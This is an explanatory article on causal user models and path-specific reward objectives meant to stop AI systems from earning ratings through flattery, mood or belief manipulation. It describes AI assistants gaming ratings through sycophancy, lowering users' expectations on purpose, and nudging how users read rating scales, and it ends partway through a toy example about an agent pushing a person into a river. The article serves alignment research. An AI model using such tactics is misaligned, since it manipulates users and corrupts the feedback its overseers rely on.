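# Modelling how users report their wellbeing, for AI rewards that count only approved routes of influence

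## Rewards that count only some routes of influence

Many AI systems learn from user feedback. People press thumbs-up on a chatbot's reply, score a conversation out of five, or answer a short survey about how they have been feeling. The developer turns these answers into a *reward*, a number that the system is trained to increase. A *report* is an answer about satisfaction or wellbeing used in this way. Reinforcement learning, the usual training method, makes behaviour more likely when a high reward follows it.

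A user's report can go up for very different reasons. Someone who asks an assistant how to get a deposit back from a landlord might give five stars because the advice was sound and they got the money back, or because the assistant told them they had handled the dispute brilliantly, which cheered them up and made them think highly of the assistant. The training process receives the same number either way and reinforces the behaviour just as strongly. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes a slower version of the problem. A personal assistant that regularly asks its user how satisfied they are, and is trained to optimise the answers, may learn behaviour that makes the user easier to satisfy, for instance by making them more inclined to give high scores in general.

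One proposed remedy is a reward that would count only the part of the change in a user's report that came through *approved routes*, such as the system having been useful, rather than through working on the user's mood or beliefs. Computing this reward requires an account of the *reporting process*, the causal steps inside a person that lead from what happened to the answer they give. A *user model* is an explicit or learned model of how a system's actions change a user's states and reports. Researchers disagree about who could supply a good user model, and some would rather not use one.

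### High ratings without the benefit

The problem matters because ratings often seem not to track what an assistant has done for people. The evidence comes from recent experiments on *sycophancy*, the tendency of language models to agree with users and flatter them to excess. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments, with 2,405 participants in total, on advice about conflicts with other people. Participants received replies that either endorsed the user's conduct or did not. They rated the endorsing replies about 9 to 15% higher in quality and trusted their source more. Those replies also left people less willing to apologise or mend things, by roughly 28%, 21% and 10% in the three experiments respectively. In the first two, participants imagined being a person in a dispute whom an online forum had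 judged to be in the wrong, so endorsement was bad advice by a fairly clear standard. The third used participants' own past conflicts and had only their side of the story, so the drop there is harder to interpret as a harm.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave one language model four sets of instructions and randomly assigned people to the resulting versions. After repeated pushback on factual questions, the version told to put accuracy before agreement was 81.9% accurate, against 59.6% for the model with no special instructions. People who discussed policy questions with the accuracy-first version rated their satisfaction at 3.76 out of 5, against 4.41 for the model with no special instructions. In a separate email-writing study, the quality of the final drafts did not detectably differ between versions. The instructions changed tone as well as agreement, though,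 so bluntness may partly explain the lower satisfaction. Cheng and colleagues varied tone separately in one of their experiments, and a warmer style had no significant effect of its own on quality ratings.

Training on such judgements can pass the preference on to the system. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit a reward model to people's judgements and then train the system to score well on it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) concludes that the second stage increases sycophancy when the reward model favours agreeing with the user's stated view over correcting it. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes chatbots run in production, judged its models of user thumbs-up unsuitable for direct optimisation, partly because users tend to press the button at the end of a conversation, when flattery is common.

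The two user experiments compare one assistant with another and measure the total difference. Cheng and colleagues found that ratings and trust rose together, but randomly assigning users to two kinds of reply does not show how much the added trust raised the ratings. Estimating that requires a causal model.

### A small causal model of a rating

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models*, a causal model predicts how a system behaves, including what would happen if someone intervened in it. A *structural causal model* does this with a set of variables and an equation for each variable that the model explains. The equation gives the variable's value in terms of its direct causes and of background factors $u$ outside the model: $x = f(\text{direct causes of } x,\ u)$. The model's *causal graph* has an arrow from each cause to every variable it directly affects.

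Five variables are enough for a working example:

- $A$ is the action the assistant takes.
- $E$ is what the conversation did for the user.
- $M$ is the user's mood.
- $B$ is the user's belief about how good the assistant is.
- $R$ is the rating, which serves as the report.

The action fixes $E$ and $B$ directly. Mood and rating follow from two equations:

$$M = 0.5E + m(A)$$

$$R = E + 0.8M + 0.5B$$

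The term $m(A)$ is the lift in mood that the action produces directly, for example through compliments. The term $0.5E$ is included because people feel better when something has gone well for them. If the assistant does nothing, every variable is zero. The model leaves out background factors, so the same action always leads to the same rating.

The action can influence the rating along four paths: $A \to E \to R$, $A \to E \to M \to R$, $A \to M \to R$ and $A \to B \to R$. Two of these pass through mood. Along $A \to E \to M \to R$ the user feels better because the conversation did them some good, but along $A \to M \to R$ it is because the assistant repeatedly complimented them.

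The assistant now chooses between two actions. "Help" benefits the user a lot and has no other effect ($E = 2$, $m = 0$, $B = 0$). "Flattery" benefits the user a little and also lifts their mood and their opinion of the assistant ($E = 0.5$, $m = 4$, $B = 4$).

| Action | $E$ | $m(A)$ | $B$ | $M$ | $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Help | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.8 |
| Flattery | 0.5 | 4 | 4 | 4.25 | 5.9 |

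An *intervention*, written $do(A = a)$, replaces whatever normally determines the variable $A$ with the constant $a$ and leaves the other equations unchanged. This differs from observing that $A = a$. For example, users who seek out a flattering assistant may already have been cheerful, so comparing their ratings with other people's could mix the effect of that cheerfulness with the effect of the flattery. Let $R_a$ be the rating that would result from $do(A = a)$.

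The *total effect* of an action is the whole change in the report that it causes, by every route together, in comparison with some *baseline* action $a^*$:

$$TE(a, a^*) = R_a - R_{a^*}$$

With real users, who differ from one another, one takes the average of each term. A controlled experiment that randomises the action measures this quantity, as Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, points out; the paper dates from 2001 and is the source of much of the vocabulary here. With "nothing" as the baseline, the total effects are

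$$\text{help: } 2 + 0.8 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0 = 2.8$$

$$\text{flattery: } 0.5 + 0.8 \times 4.25 + 0.5 \times 4 = 5.9$$

Training that maximises the rating therefore leads to flattery, which receives more than twice the reward but provides only a quarter of the benefit. This result does not depend on the exact figure of 4. If flattery raised $m$ and $B$ by the same amount $k$, its total effect would be $0.7 + 1.3k$, which is more than 2.8 for any $k$ above about 1.6.

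The numbers are invented, and the weights 0.8 and 0.5 stand in for quantities that someone would have to estimate from how people actually rate things. Treating $E$ as the thing of value is also a stipulation, made so that the example has a right answer to check a proposed reward against. A person who thinks that feeling good is part of wellbeing would want $M$ to count in its own right, and by that standard the flatterer gives the user a real good, though perhaps a short-lived one.

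### Following one route at a time

Holding mood constant and rewarding only the remaining change in the rating would discard too much. Help lifts the user's mood by 1 because it did them some good, and this adds 0.8 to the rating. Fixing $M$ at zero would remove that 0.8 along with the effect of the compliments. Pearl makes the same observation about a drug that causes headaches. Removing the headaches the drug causes differs from setting "headache" to zero, since patients also get headaches for other reasons. To learn how the drug would perform without the side effect, a manufacturer has to switch off the path from drug to headache and leave the other causes of headache in place.

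A *path-specific effect* does this for any chosen set of paths, $g$. The new action affects what passes along the arrows in $g$, while every other arrow carries the value it would have carried under the baseline. The resulting change in the report is the path-specific effect, $SE_g(a, a^*)$.

For flattery along the single path $A \to M \to R$, the mood equation uses the new $m = 4 $ but the baseline $E = 0$, so $M = 4$. The rating equation uses this mood and the baseline values of $E$ and $B$, both zero, so $R = 0.8 \times 4 = 3.2$. More than half of flattery's 5.9 points therefore come from its direct effect on mood. The same calculation for $A \to B \to R$ gives $0.5 \times 4 = 2$.

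In this example the effects along the separate routes add up to the total effect because every equation is linear, but in general they need not. Pearl imagines a patient who takes aspirin only when on a certain drug, and for whom the drug works only in the presence of aspirin. If the patient gets the drug but is kept from taking aspirin, the drug has no effect. If aspirin alone also does nothing for the disease, then giving the patient as much aspirin as the drug would have prompted, without the drug, has no effect either. The effect along each route is zero, although the patient recovers when given the drug and allowed to take aspirin.

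*Counterfactual Graphical Models for Longitudinal Mediation Analysis with Unobserved Confounding* (Shpitser, 2012) splits the total effect into the effect along the chosen paths and the effect along all the others. These two effects always add up to the total, because the second is measured with the chosen paths already active. For the aspirin patient, the entire recovery is therefore credited to whichever route is counted second. Ratings could easily behave the same way. If a compliment moves a user's rating only when the AI also gave real help, the credit given to usefulness will depend partly on the order in which the routes are counted.

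### Who supplies the model

Under a *path-specific objective*, training targets the path-specific effect along approved routes instead of the total effect. The objective's value depends on the user model behind it, and the literature contains four views on where that model should come from.

1. The designer draws the causal graph and names the approved routes, as Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose for things like political beliefs, which are hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate influence.
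2. A learning algorithm builds the user model from records of past behaviour, which is how Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, predict the changes in preference that a recommender would cause before anyone deploys it.
3. The designer arranges the reward so that no model of the user's mind is necessary, either by collecting feedback on an action other than the one the system carries out, the method of Uesato and colleagues, or by optimising each step only for its immediate reward and an overseer's forecast of its usefulness, the method of Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*.
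4. Approving a route is a value judgement that no model can settle, a position that draws support from Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, who compared eight objectives for people whose preferences change and found that every one either risked undesirable influence or was too cautious to be practical.

The first disagreement is over measurement. Randomised experiments measure total effects, and Farquhar and colleagues (2022) accept that, beyond a single time step, experiments cannot recover the path-specific effects their method needs without further assumptions. They also list as open problems how to choose the graph's variables and how to observe psychological states such as beliefs. Learning from behavioural records means the designer does not have to specify how preferences change, but Carroll and colleagues still have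 to assume a rule that connects users' hidden preferences to their recorded choices.

Another dispute concerns errors in the user model. If the model is wrong about how people arrive at their ratings, some of the reward for flattery can be counted as reward for usefulness. Reward that gets through an unapproved route in this way is a *leak*, and training will strengthen whatever behaviour produces it. Doing without a user model removes that source of error but gives narrower protection. *MONA* states that its method cannot stop sycophancy within a single reply.

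The last dispute is about which routes to approve. Data might show how much solving a problem improves someone's mood, and how much the better mood raises the rating. Whether the assistant should earn the 0.8 points that come through $A \to E \to M \to R$ is a different kind of question, and those who hold the fourth view think it arises for every route in the graph.

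## How a person arrives at a rating

The working example gave mood a weight of 0.8 and belief a weight of 0.5, with no evidence for either. Psychologists and survey researchers have studied for decades how people answer questions about satisfaction. Their findings help a designer decide which arrows belong in the graph, but are much less useful for setting the weights.

### From question to answer

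Survey researchers usually divide answering a question into four steps: understanding the question, recalling relevant information, forming a judgement and choosing an answer. *The Psychology of Survey Response* (Tourangeau, Rips and Rasinski, 2000) breaks each step into smaller operations, and Effortmark's *Book review* reproduces the list. For example, recall includes filling in missing details, and choosing an answer includes editing it.

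Suppose the user with the landlord problem now sees "How satisfied were you with this conversation?" above a row of five stars. First they decide whether the question is about the advice, the assistant's manner or how the dispute turned out. Then they think back, and a compliment in the last message may come to mind more readily than a useful paragraph from ten minutes earlier. They judge what they remember, probably against what they had expected. Finally they decide whether "pretty good" means four stars or five, and they may add a star because a low score feels rude.

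*Diverging ideas of health* (Lazarevič and Brandt, 2020) applies much the same account to how people rate their own health. In this version, people also choose a reference frame, such as others their age or themselves some years ago. Among 61,365 people aged 50 or over in fifteen countries, information about physical functioning, diseases, pain, mental health and health behaviour accounted for 51% of the variation in women's ratings and 48% in men's. The remaining variation may partly reflect aspects of health that the survey didn't cover, but reference frames and habits of answering could also account for much of it.

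Mood can affect this process at two points. A cheerful person may recall more good moments, and may also take the cheerfulness as a sign that things went well. The single arrow $M \to R$ in the working example therefore stands for at least two processes. At the judgement step, a user may fill gaps with a belief that the assistant is competent, for instance when they have not yet tried the advice. Expectations give the user a standard of comparison, and habits of using the scale affect which number they pick.

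The four steps are also incomplete. Tourangeau (2018), in *The survey response process from a cognitive viewpoint*, recommends supplementing them with work on *satisficing* (settling for a good-enough answer) and on the survey as a kind of conversation. Both draw attention to motivation and social pressure, so a designer might need variables for how much effort the user puts into the rating and how awkward it feels to mark down a friendly assistant.

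### Passing mood and life satisfaction

Mood can affect answers to a question about life as a whole differently from answers to a question about one conversation. *What do Subjective Well-Being Judgments Mean* describes three ways people might answer the question about life as a whole. They could assess each area of their life and combine the results, go by whatever comes to mind, or remember how happy they generally take themselves to be. Someone who relied on that memory would give much the same answer whatever an assistant had told them that afternoon.

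The classic evidence that mood affects the answer comes from two experiments by the psychologists Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore, published in 1983 as *Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being*. In one, 61 undergraduates sat in a small, dark, soundproofed room, where each described a happy or a sad event from their own life and then rated their life overall. The experimenters told some participants that the room had made earlier students tense and depressed, told others that it had made them elated, and told a control group nothing (Schwarz and Clore 2003, *Mood as Information*). Participants who had described a sad event gave lower ratings, unless they could blame the room for how they felt. Describing a sad event should bring other sad memories to mind whatever participants believe about the room, so Schwarz and Clore concluded that people were using the feeling itself as information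 about their lives.

The other experiment was a telephone survey of 84 people on sunny and rainy days. Respondents were more satisfied with their lives when it was sunny, unless the interviewer had begun by asking about the weather.

If this account is right, the strength of the arrow from mood to rating depends on where people think their mood came from. The experiments give little reason to expect that users who notice flattery would discount its effect in the same way, because in both experiments drawing attention to a possible cause made a difference only to people in a low mood. The samples were also small. Each experiment had six conditions, with about 10 people per condition in the room and 14 on the telephone.

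Later studies have cast doubt on the weather result. Simonsohn (2015), in *Rain & Happiness*, puts the original difference between sunny and rainy days at 1.7 points on a 10-point scale, or about one standard deviation. That is larger than the difference of about 1.5 points between people who married in the past year and people who lost a spouse in that time. Feddersen and colleagues matched weather records to some 90,000 observations from an Australian household survey and found practically no effect. Lucas and Lawless found no effect in a sample of a million Americans, even on days unusually sunny or cloudy for the season.

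These studies differ from the original in ways that might matter. Schwarz and Clore's interviewers called on the first sunny days of spring and during a spell of rain, while the Australian survey covered the whole year. The Australian respondents also answered many other questions first, and might have attributed their mood to one of those. Simonsohn finds neither explanation persuasive. He argues that the rainy days produced the 1983 effect, and that they came several days into a wet spell, so they differed little from the days before. Like the Australian respondents, the students had also made other judgements before the interview, in their case for hours.

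*The Cornerstone of Research on Subjective Well-Being*, a handbook chapter, cites work by Yap and colleagues, among others, as evidence that passing mood generally has small effects on wellbeing ratings. *Understanding short-term variability in life satisfaction*, by Willroth, John and colleagues, proposes that people differ in how they evaluate their lives. If so, some people's ratings could follow their mood even though the average effect is small.

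These results do not justify removing the arrow from mood to rating. Simonsohn acknowledges that the failure to find the weather effect does not refute the theory behind it. The large surveys did not measure mood, and weather seems to change mood very little, so they cannot show what a larger improvement in mood would do. A run of compliments might well cheer someone up more than a sunny morning does. A star rating also comes straight after the compliments and concerns the assistant that gave them, whereas people judging their life satisfaction have much else to consider. The 1983 figure for mood's influence on life satisfaction is probably far too high, but a designer who used the weather surveys to set mood's weight in star ratings would be relying on evidence about a different question.

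### An equation for momentary happiness

The most thoroughly tested quantitative model concerns a third kind of question, "How happy are you at this moment?" Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014), in *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, asked people this every two or three rounds while they gambled for small sums. In each round a participant chose between a certain amount of money and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes. The model predicts the happiness rating after round $t$:

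$$H_t = w_0 + w_1\sum_{j=1}^{t}\gamma^{t-j}CR_j + w_2\sum_{j=1}^{t}\gamma^{t-j}EV_j + w_3\sum_{j=1}^{t}\gamma^{t-j}RPE_j$$

- $CR_j$ is the certain reward, if the participant took the certain amount in round $j$.
- $EV_j$ is the expected value of the gamble, meaning the average of its two outcomes, if they gambled instead.
- $RPE_j$ is the *reward prediction error*, the outcome of the gamble minus its expected value.
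- $w_0$ is the person's baseline, and $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ are the weights on the three kinds of event.
- $\gamma$ is a forgetting factor between 0 and 1, which makes older events count for less.

Terms for the option not taken are zero. The forgetting factor averaged 0.61 in the first experiment, and at that value a reward from five rounds ago has 8% of the influence of one that has just arrived.

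The prediction error gives expectations a peculiar role. Suppose the weight on expected value is 0.3, the weight on prediction error is 0.5, and the outcome is worth 10. Someone who expected 10 gets no surprise, while someone who expected 4 gets a pleasant one:

$$\text{expected 10: } 0.3 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 0 = 3.0$$

$$\text{expected 4: } 0.3 \times 4 + 0.5 \times 6 = 4.2$$

The outcome is the same, but the person with lower expectations gives a rating 1.2 points higher. For any outcome $O$ and expectation $X$, the contribution to the rating is

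$$w_2X + w_3(O - X) = w_3O - (w_3 - w_2)X$$

If $w_3$ is larger than $w_2$, lowering the user's expectation raises their later rating. An assistant could exploit this by telling the user that landlords almost never return deposits, then giving the same advice it would have given anyway.

Rutledge and colleagues use their model to predict that the average passenger would be happier after news of a one-hour delay if the airline had first announced a 50% chance of a six-hour delay. If each hour of delay counts as −1 and the alternative to the six-hour delay was no delay, the expected value is −3 and the prediction error is +2. With the weights above, the total is $-0.9 + 1.0 = 0.1$, which is slightly above the passenger's baseline. An unannounced one-hour delay would contribute −0.5.

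Low expectations make a person less happy while waiting for the outcome. During the wait, the person who expects 10 gets 3.0 points from anticipation, and the person who expects 4 gets only 1.2. A developer who asks for a rating only at the end would never record that loss, and training would reward the assistant for the later gain. A survey sent a week later might miss the gain as well, because with a forgetting factor of 0.61, that 1.2-point advantage shrinks to about 0.1 after five further events.

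### How well the equation holds up

The expectation effect depends on prediction errors having a larger weight than expected values. Rutledge and colleagues found this larger weight in their first experiment, which scanned the brains of 26 people. On average, the equation accounted for 47% of the variation in a participant's ratings ($R^2 = 0.47$). Participants' money grew from £20 to an average of £28.51 over 150 rounds, but their happiness did not rise.

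Two more laboratory experiments gave the same pattern of weights. One, with 22 people, kept the running total on the screen to test whether participants were really reporting how much they thought they had won. The other, with 21 people, hid the outcomes of about half the gambles. In that experiment, choosing a gamble with a good expected value made people happier even when they never learned the result.

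The team then put a 30-round version into a smartphone game, where 18,420 anonymous, unpaid players made more than 200,000 ratings. They divided the players into 92 groups of about 200. All three weights were positive in every group, and prediction errors had a larger weight than expected values in all but one. The result also held when they used only each player's first rating after a choice, before anyone had much practice with the scale.

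In *Testing a computational model of subjective well-being*, Vanhasbroeck, Devos and colleagues (2021) independently repeated the laboratory task with 50 people, after preregistering their main analysis. With ratings on a scale from 0 to 1 and amounts in euros, the average weights were 0.14 for certain rewards, 0.06 for expected values and 0.15 for prediction errors. At those weights, a person who expected one euro less gives a rating 0.09 higher after the same outcome.

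The comparison with rival models did not replicate as well. Rutledge and colleagues had found that their equation did better than the alternatives they tried, but in the new data several of those alternatives did about as well. The original equation best described only 26% of participants. Another 20% were best described by a model that used only the rewards they received, not their expectations. If that model holds for a user, an assistant would gain nothing by making that user pessimistic.

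Blain and Rutledge (2020), in *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, raise a different difficulty, which is what the expectation is an expectation of. Their 75 participants repeatedly bet on one of two racing cars. The prize for each car was visible and random, but participants had to learn from experience which car was more likely to win. The model updates the estimated chance of winning, $P$, after each race by a fraction $\alpha$ of the surprise:

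$$P_{t+1} = P_t + \alpha(\text{outcome}_t - P_t)$$

The outcome is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and the term in brackets is a *probability prediction error*. Happiness followed these errors much more closely than it followed reward prediction errors, which also depend on the size of the prize. The surprise of winning affected people's happiness more than the amount they won. In the landlord case, the user might respond to being right about whether the assistant could help, to the sum recovered, or to both, and a designer would have to find out which.

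Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) also found differences between people in the largest recent study, *Dissociable roles of reward prediction error in the contrasting mood dynamics*, which had 2,043 participants across five experiments, four of which used the gambling task. They added a term $\beta_t t$ to the equation so that ratings could drift steadily over a session, and used questionnaires to separate traits specific to depression from traits specific to anxiety. People with more of the depression-specific traits reacted less to prediction errors. Outside the clinical sample, people with more of the anxiety-specific traits reacted more, but this link was weak. It was statistically significant in only one of the three non-clinical datasets when each was analysed separately, and the pooled correlation was between 0.02 and 0.14.

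| Study and sample | People | Average $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Rutledge and colleagues, scanner experiment | 26 | 0.47 |
| Vanhasbroeck and colleagues | 50 | 0.54 |
| Blain and Rutledge, fixed chances of winning | 75 | 0.58 |
| Blain and Rutledge, changing chances of winning | 75 | 0.62 |
| Wang and colleagues, laboratory | 44 | 0.67 |
| Wang and colleagues, first online sample | 747 | 0.69 |
| Wang and colleagues, second online sample | 235 | 0.64 |
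| Wang and colleagues, patients with affective disorders | 116 | 0.47 |

These figures are high for a model of feelings, but they are not strictly comparable, because Blain and Rutledge used different variables and Wang and colleagues added the drift term. They also come from fitting the weights to each person's own ratings. When Rutledge and colleagues used weights from the scanner experiment to predict ratings in their other experiments, the median $R^2$ was only somewhat above 0.23. A developer who applied average weights to new users could expect a similarly low fit.

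Differences in people's weights also matter for the expectation effect. If the weight on prediction errors in the worked example falls from 0.5 to 0.3, the rating is 3.0 whether the user expected 10 or 4, so the assistant gains nothing by lowering the user's expectations. A user model with the same weights for everyone would misjudge that gain for many people.

### What the equation leaves open

Every test of the equation uses what people say about their happiness, so a good fit is compatible with more than one causal graph. Let $X$ stand for the user's expectation. Lowering it may make the outcome feel better, which gives the path $A \to X \to M \to R$. Alternatively, the user may feel the same but compare the outcome with the expectation when choosing a number, which gives $A \to X \to R$. Both graphs can produce identical ratings. A designer willing to reward real improvements in mood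 would need to know which graph is correct, and telling them apart requires measuring the effect along one route.

In the brain scans, activity in the ventral striatum, a region involved in processing rewards, varied with the same expectations and prediction errors as the ratings did. That makes it somewhat less likely that the pattern arises only when people choose a number. But when Rutledge and colleagues tested whether events affected happiness through this activity, the result was not significant.

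It is also unclear how far a gambling task resembles ordinary life. Vanhasbroeck and colleagues warn that the equation's terms belong to a choice between a certain and an uncertain amount, whereas in life every option may be uncertain. A request for advice has no displayed odds and no agreed value for the outcome. In *The social contingency of momentary subjective well-being* (Rutledge, de Berker and colleagues, 2016), happiness also depended partly on what a partner received, and inequality lowered it even when participants came out ahead.

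The equation also covers only the effect of events on mood. In *Mood as Representation of Momentum*, Eldar, Rutledge and colleagues (2016) review evidence that mood also changes how people experience the next event. In one experiment, participants won or lost $7 in a wheel-of-fortune draw between two games with different slot machines. The two sets of machines paid out at similar rates. But among participants who had described themselves as emotionally unstable, winners later preferred the machines they had played after the draw, when they were in a better mood, and losers preferred the machines they had played before it.

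A causal graph can represent this if it has separate variables for each moment, with an arrow from mood at one moment to the perceived value of what comes next. A compliment at the start of a conversation could make later advice seem more valuable than it was, so some of the effect of flattery would reach the rating through an approved route, the user's experience of being helped.

### What a seven means

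A person whose feelings have not changed may still give a different number in a later survey if the points on the scale have come to mean something different to them. Fabian (2021) calls this change in meaning *scale norming* in *Scale Norming Undermines the Use of Life Satisfaction Scale Data*. In one of the paper's illustrations, a person's answer rises from 4 out of 10 to 6 while their satisfaction stays constant. A system rewarded for the answer would gain two points although the person's satisfaction had not improved.

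The reverse can also happen. New Zealand gives visas to people from Tonga by lottery, and Stillman and colleagues asked winners and losers to place themselves on a ten-step ladder from poorest to richest. The migrants had higher real incomes on average but put themselves no higher than the people who had stayed. The migrants also said they were now about 0.75 of a step above where they had been in Tonga. Fabian thinks they did notice an improvement but had stretched the ladder to include the wealth they now saw around them.

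Scale norming differs from *adaptation*, in which the feeling itself returns towards its old level after a change in circumstances. With scale norming, the person still feels better but the rating doesn't show it. One cause is that the scale has a maximum. A person who has already answered 8 out of 10 and expects life to keep improving may keep answering 8 to leave room for higher ratings later. Five-star ratings seem especially prone to this, since a user who gives five stars in the first week can't give a higher rating if the assistant later improves.

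In a user model, the user's interpretation of the rating scale is another variable between experience and report, and an assistant may be able to influence it. For example, the assistant could mention that most people give five stars when a reply solves their problem. That need not change the user's mood or their opinion of the assistant, so a graph that included only those two unapproved routes would omit this influence.

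Asking people whether things are better than before avoids the problem of a shifting scale but relies on memory. In a German household survey, the correlation between people's satisfaction ratings and what they recalled of those ratings a year later was only 0.5. Many researchers attribute such mismatches to faulty memory. Fabian ran two surveys, of roughly 280 and 1,050 people, designed to make faulty memory an unlikely explanation, and found that people could describe their life as getting better while giving it the same score year after year.

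## First view: the designer draws the model and names the approved routes

To stop the assistant from flattering people by writing a better reward, a designer would have to decide how highly a user should think of the assistant and how cheerful someone should be after a conversation about a landlord. Few designers could answer those questions, and some would think it wrong to try. Farquhar and colleagues (2022) argue that the designer doesn't need to know which beliefs are desirable if the system can't gain reward by changing a user's beliefs. The designer does need a causal graph, a decision about which variables in it the system should not use as a means to an end, and a way to compute the reward as though the system's action could not affect those variables.

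### Delicate state

Farquhar and colleagues call a part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to write a reward for and if deliberate influence on it can easily do harm. They give five reasons why a reward might be hard to write:

- The possible values may have no ethical ranking, as with political views.
- A ranking may exist, but the designers may not trust themselves to describe it.
- The reward may be unenforceable. A system that can rewrite its own reward function can also delete the penalty for rewriting it.
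- The law may forbid the reward, as it might if a trading system earned reward for moving a market price.
- The designer may leave the variable alone to keep roles separate, for instance because another system uses it as a measure of performance.

In the landlord example, the user's opinion of the assistant seems to qualify. The right amount of trust depends on how well the assistant can answer the question, which the designer doesn't know in advance. Compliments also raise trust easily. Mood is harder to classify. Most people would rank a good mood above a bad one, but a designer might not be able to say how much cheerfulness would make up for worse advice.

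Removing the incentive to influence a delicate state makes a system safe only if the state is also *stable*, meaning that unintended side effects on it are unlikely to be harmful. Farquhar and colleagues compare such a state to a puzzle box that comes apart when pressed in the right places but survives being used as a mallet. They also give an example from computer security, where software that makes people type "Delete my_repo" before erasing their work prevents accidents but doesn't hinder an attacker who wants to erase it. Their method removes the attacker's motive, so it suits situations where accidents are already unlikely.

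### The control incentive

The method relies on a test from *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021). The paper uses a *causal influence diagram*, a causal graph that marks some variables as the system's decisions and others as its reward. In the working example, the action $A$ is the decision and the rating $R$ is the reward.

A system has an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable $X$ if the influence of its decision on $X$ makes a difference to its reward. Let $Y$ be the total reward, and let $Y_{X_d}$ be the total reward if $X$ took the value it would have had under decision $d$ while everything else stayed as the system's own policy made it. (A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions.) The incentive exists if, for every optimal policy,

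$$\mathbb{E}[Y_{X_d}] \neq \mathbb{E}[Y]$$

where both averages take into account what the system observes before it decides.

Flattery is the optimal action in the working example, with a rating of 5.9. If the flattered user instead had the mood that help would have produced, $M = 1$, and the rest stayed the same, the rating would be $0.5 + 0.8 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 4 = 3.3$. The two ratings differ, so the assistant has a control incentive on the user's mood.

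The graph alone shows where such incentives can arise. Everitt and colleagues proved that a graph allows a control incentive on $X$, for at least some choice of equations, exactly when a directed path runs from the decision through $X$ to the reward. The paths $A \to M \to R$ and $A \to B \to R$ therefore show, before anyone estimates the weights, that the AI could have an incentive to control mood and belief. The path $A \to E \to R$ also allows a control incentive, which the designer wants.

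A test that uses no weights treats an arrow with a weight of 0.8 the same as one with a weight of 0.0008. It also assumes that the designer already knows where the arrows go.

### How the objective is built

Farquhar and colleagues divide the state of the world at each time $t$ into a delicate part $Z_t$ and a *robust* part $S_t$, which the designer is content to reward. Both parts and the action $A_t$ can affect the reward and both parts of the next state. In the landlord example, $E$ belongs to the robust part, and $M$ and $B$ make up the delicate part.

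To score an action $a$, the designer picks a baseline action $a^*$, a policy $\pi$ that stands in for the system's later choices, and a set $g$ of arrows along which the action may earn credit. The path-specific objective is the path-specific effect of $a$ on the total reward $Y$:

$$J_\pi(a) = SE_g(a, a^*)$$

The set they propose leaves out, from time $t$ onwards, every arrow that runs into the delicate state from an action or from the robust state. The objective then becomes

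$$J_\pi(a) = Y_{a,\,Z_{a^*}} - Y_{a^*}$$

The first term is the total reward if the system takes action $a$ while the delicate state develops as it would have after $a^*$. The second term is the same whichever action the system takes, so it can be left out of training.

This provably removes the incentive. Without those arrows, no directed path leads from the action to any later delicate state, so the graphical test rules out a control incentive there. The path-specific effect in the real model equals the ordinary total effect in the altered model, which lacks those arrows. A system optimal for the path-specific objective therefore has the same incentives as one that earns ordinary reward in the altered model, where influencing $Z$ does nothing.

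Arrows *out of* the delicate state remain. The assistant can still notice that a user has arrived upset and answer accordingly.

In the working example, mood and belief stay at their baseline of zero, so the rating equation reduces to $R = E$. Help earns 2.0 and flattery earns 0.5. More flattery doesn't change the reward, because mood and belief no longer count.

Help loses the 0.8 that came through $A \to E \to M \to R$, because $E \to M$ runs from the robust state into the delicate one. A designer could choose a set $g$ that keeps $E \to M$ and drops only the direct arrow from action to mood. Help would then earn 2.8 again and flattery would earn $0.5 + 0.8 \times 0.25 = 0.7$, so help would still rank above flattery. But the proof doesn't cover this version, since a path from the action through mood to the rating is open again. The open path is harmless as long as mood rises by exactly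 half of any benefit. If some kinds of help cheer people up more than others, the assistant would earn extra for choosing those.

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes this kind of training as hiding an incentive. The system optimises in a causal model that the designer has deliberately made inaccurate, but its actions affect real users as much as before. Removing the incentive would mean limiting what the system can do to people, for instance by restricting its actions. Because the incentive is only hidden, a developer who trained several assistants with a path-specific objective and then released the one with the best average star rating would be selecting on the total effect again.

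### Filling in the delicate state

Computing the objective requires values for $Z_{a^*}$, the course that mood and belief would have taken after the baseline action. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to obtain these values.

- A *policy baseline* uses a policy the designer trusts and simulates how the delicate state would develop under it. For the assistant, this could be a plain version that answers the question and never comments on the user. The designer needs a simulation good enough to predict how people would react to it.
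- A *state baseline* uses a rule for how the delicate state tends to change by itself, such as "a bad mood fades by half every hour".
- A *fixed state* keeps the delicate state at its present value. This requires only a measurement at the start, and it is reasonable when little would have changed anyway.

They consider the policy baseline the most principled and treat the other two as approximations. In every case, the filled-in value must not depend on anything the action affects, because that would reopen the path into the delicate state. It must also not depend on the policy in training, or the usual guarantees that training will converge no longer apply. If the designer fills in the values that the current policy produces, the result is ordinary reinforcement learning.

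All three baselines rank the actions the same way in the working example, because the equations are linear and a different starting mood adds the same constant to every rating. The rankings can differ when the delicate state affects how well help works. Suppose a wary user acts on advice only after coming to trust the assistant. If trust is fixed at its initial level, good advice has no effect in the model and so earns no credit, but it does earn credit under a policy baseline in which the plain assistant would have won some trust.

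### The person on the path

In the smaller of the two experiments in Farquhar and colleagues' paper, a toy problem, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. Taking the long path earns a reward of 1, because the ice cream has mostly melted by the time the agent arrives. Taking the short path would earn 10, but a person is standing on it. The third action is to barge the person into the river, which earns nothing in itself but clears the short path.

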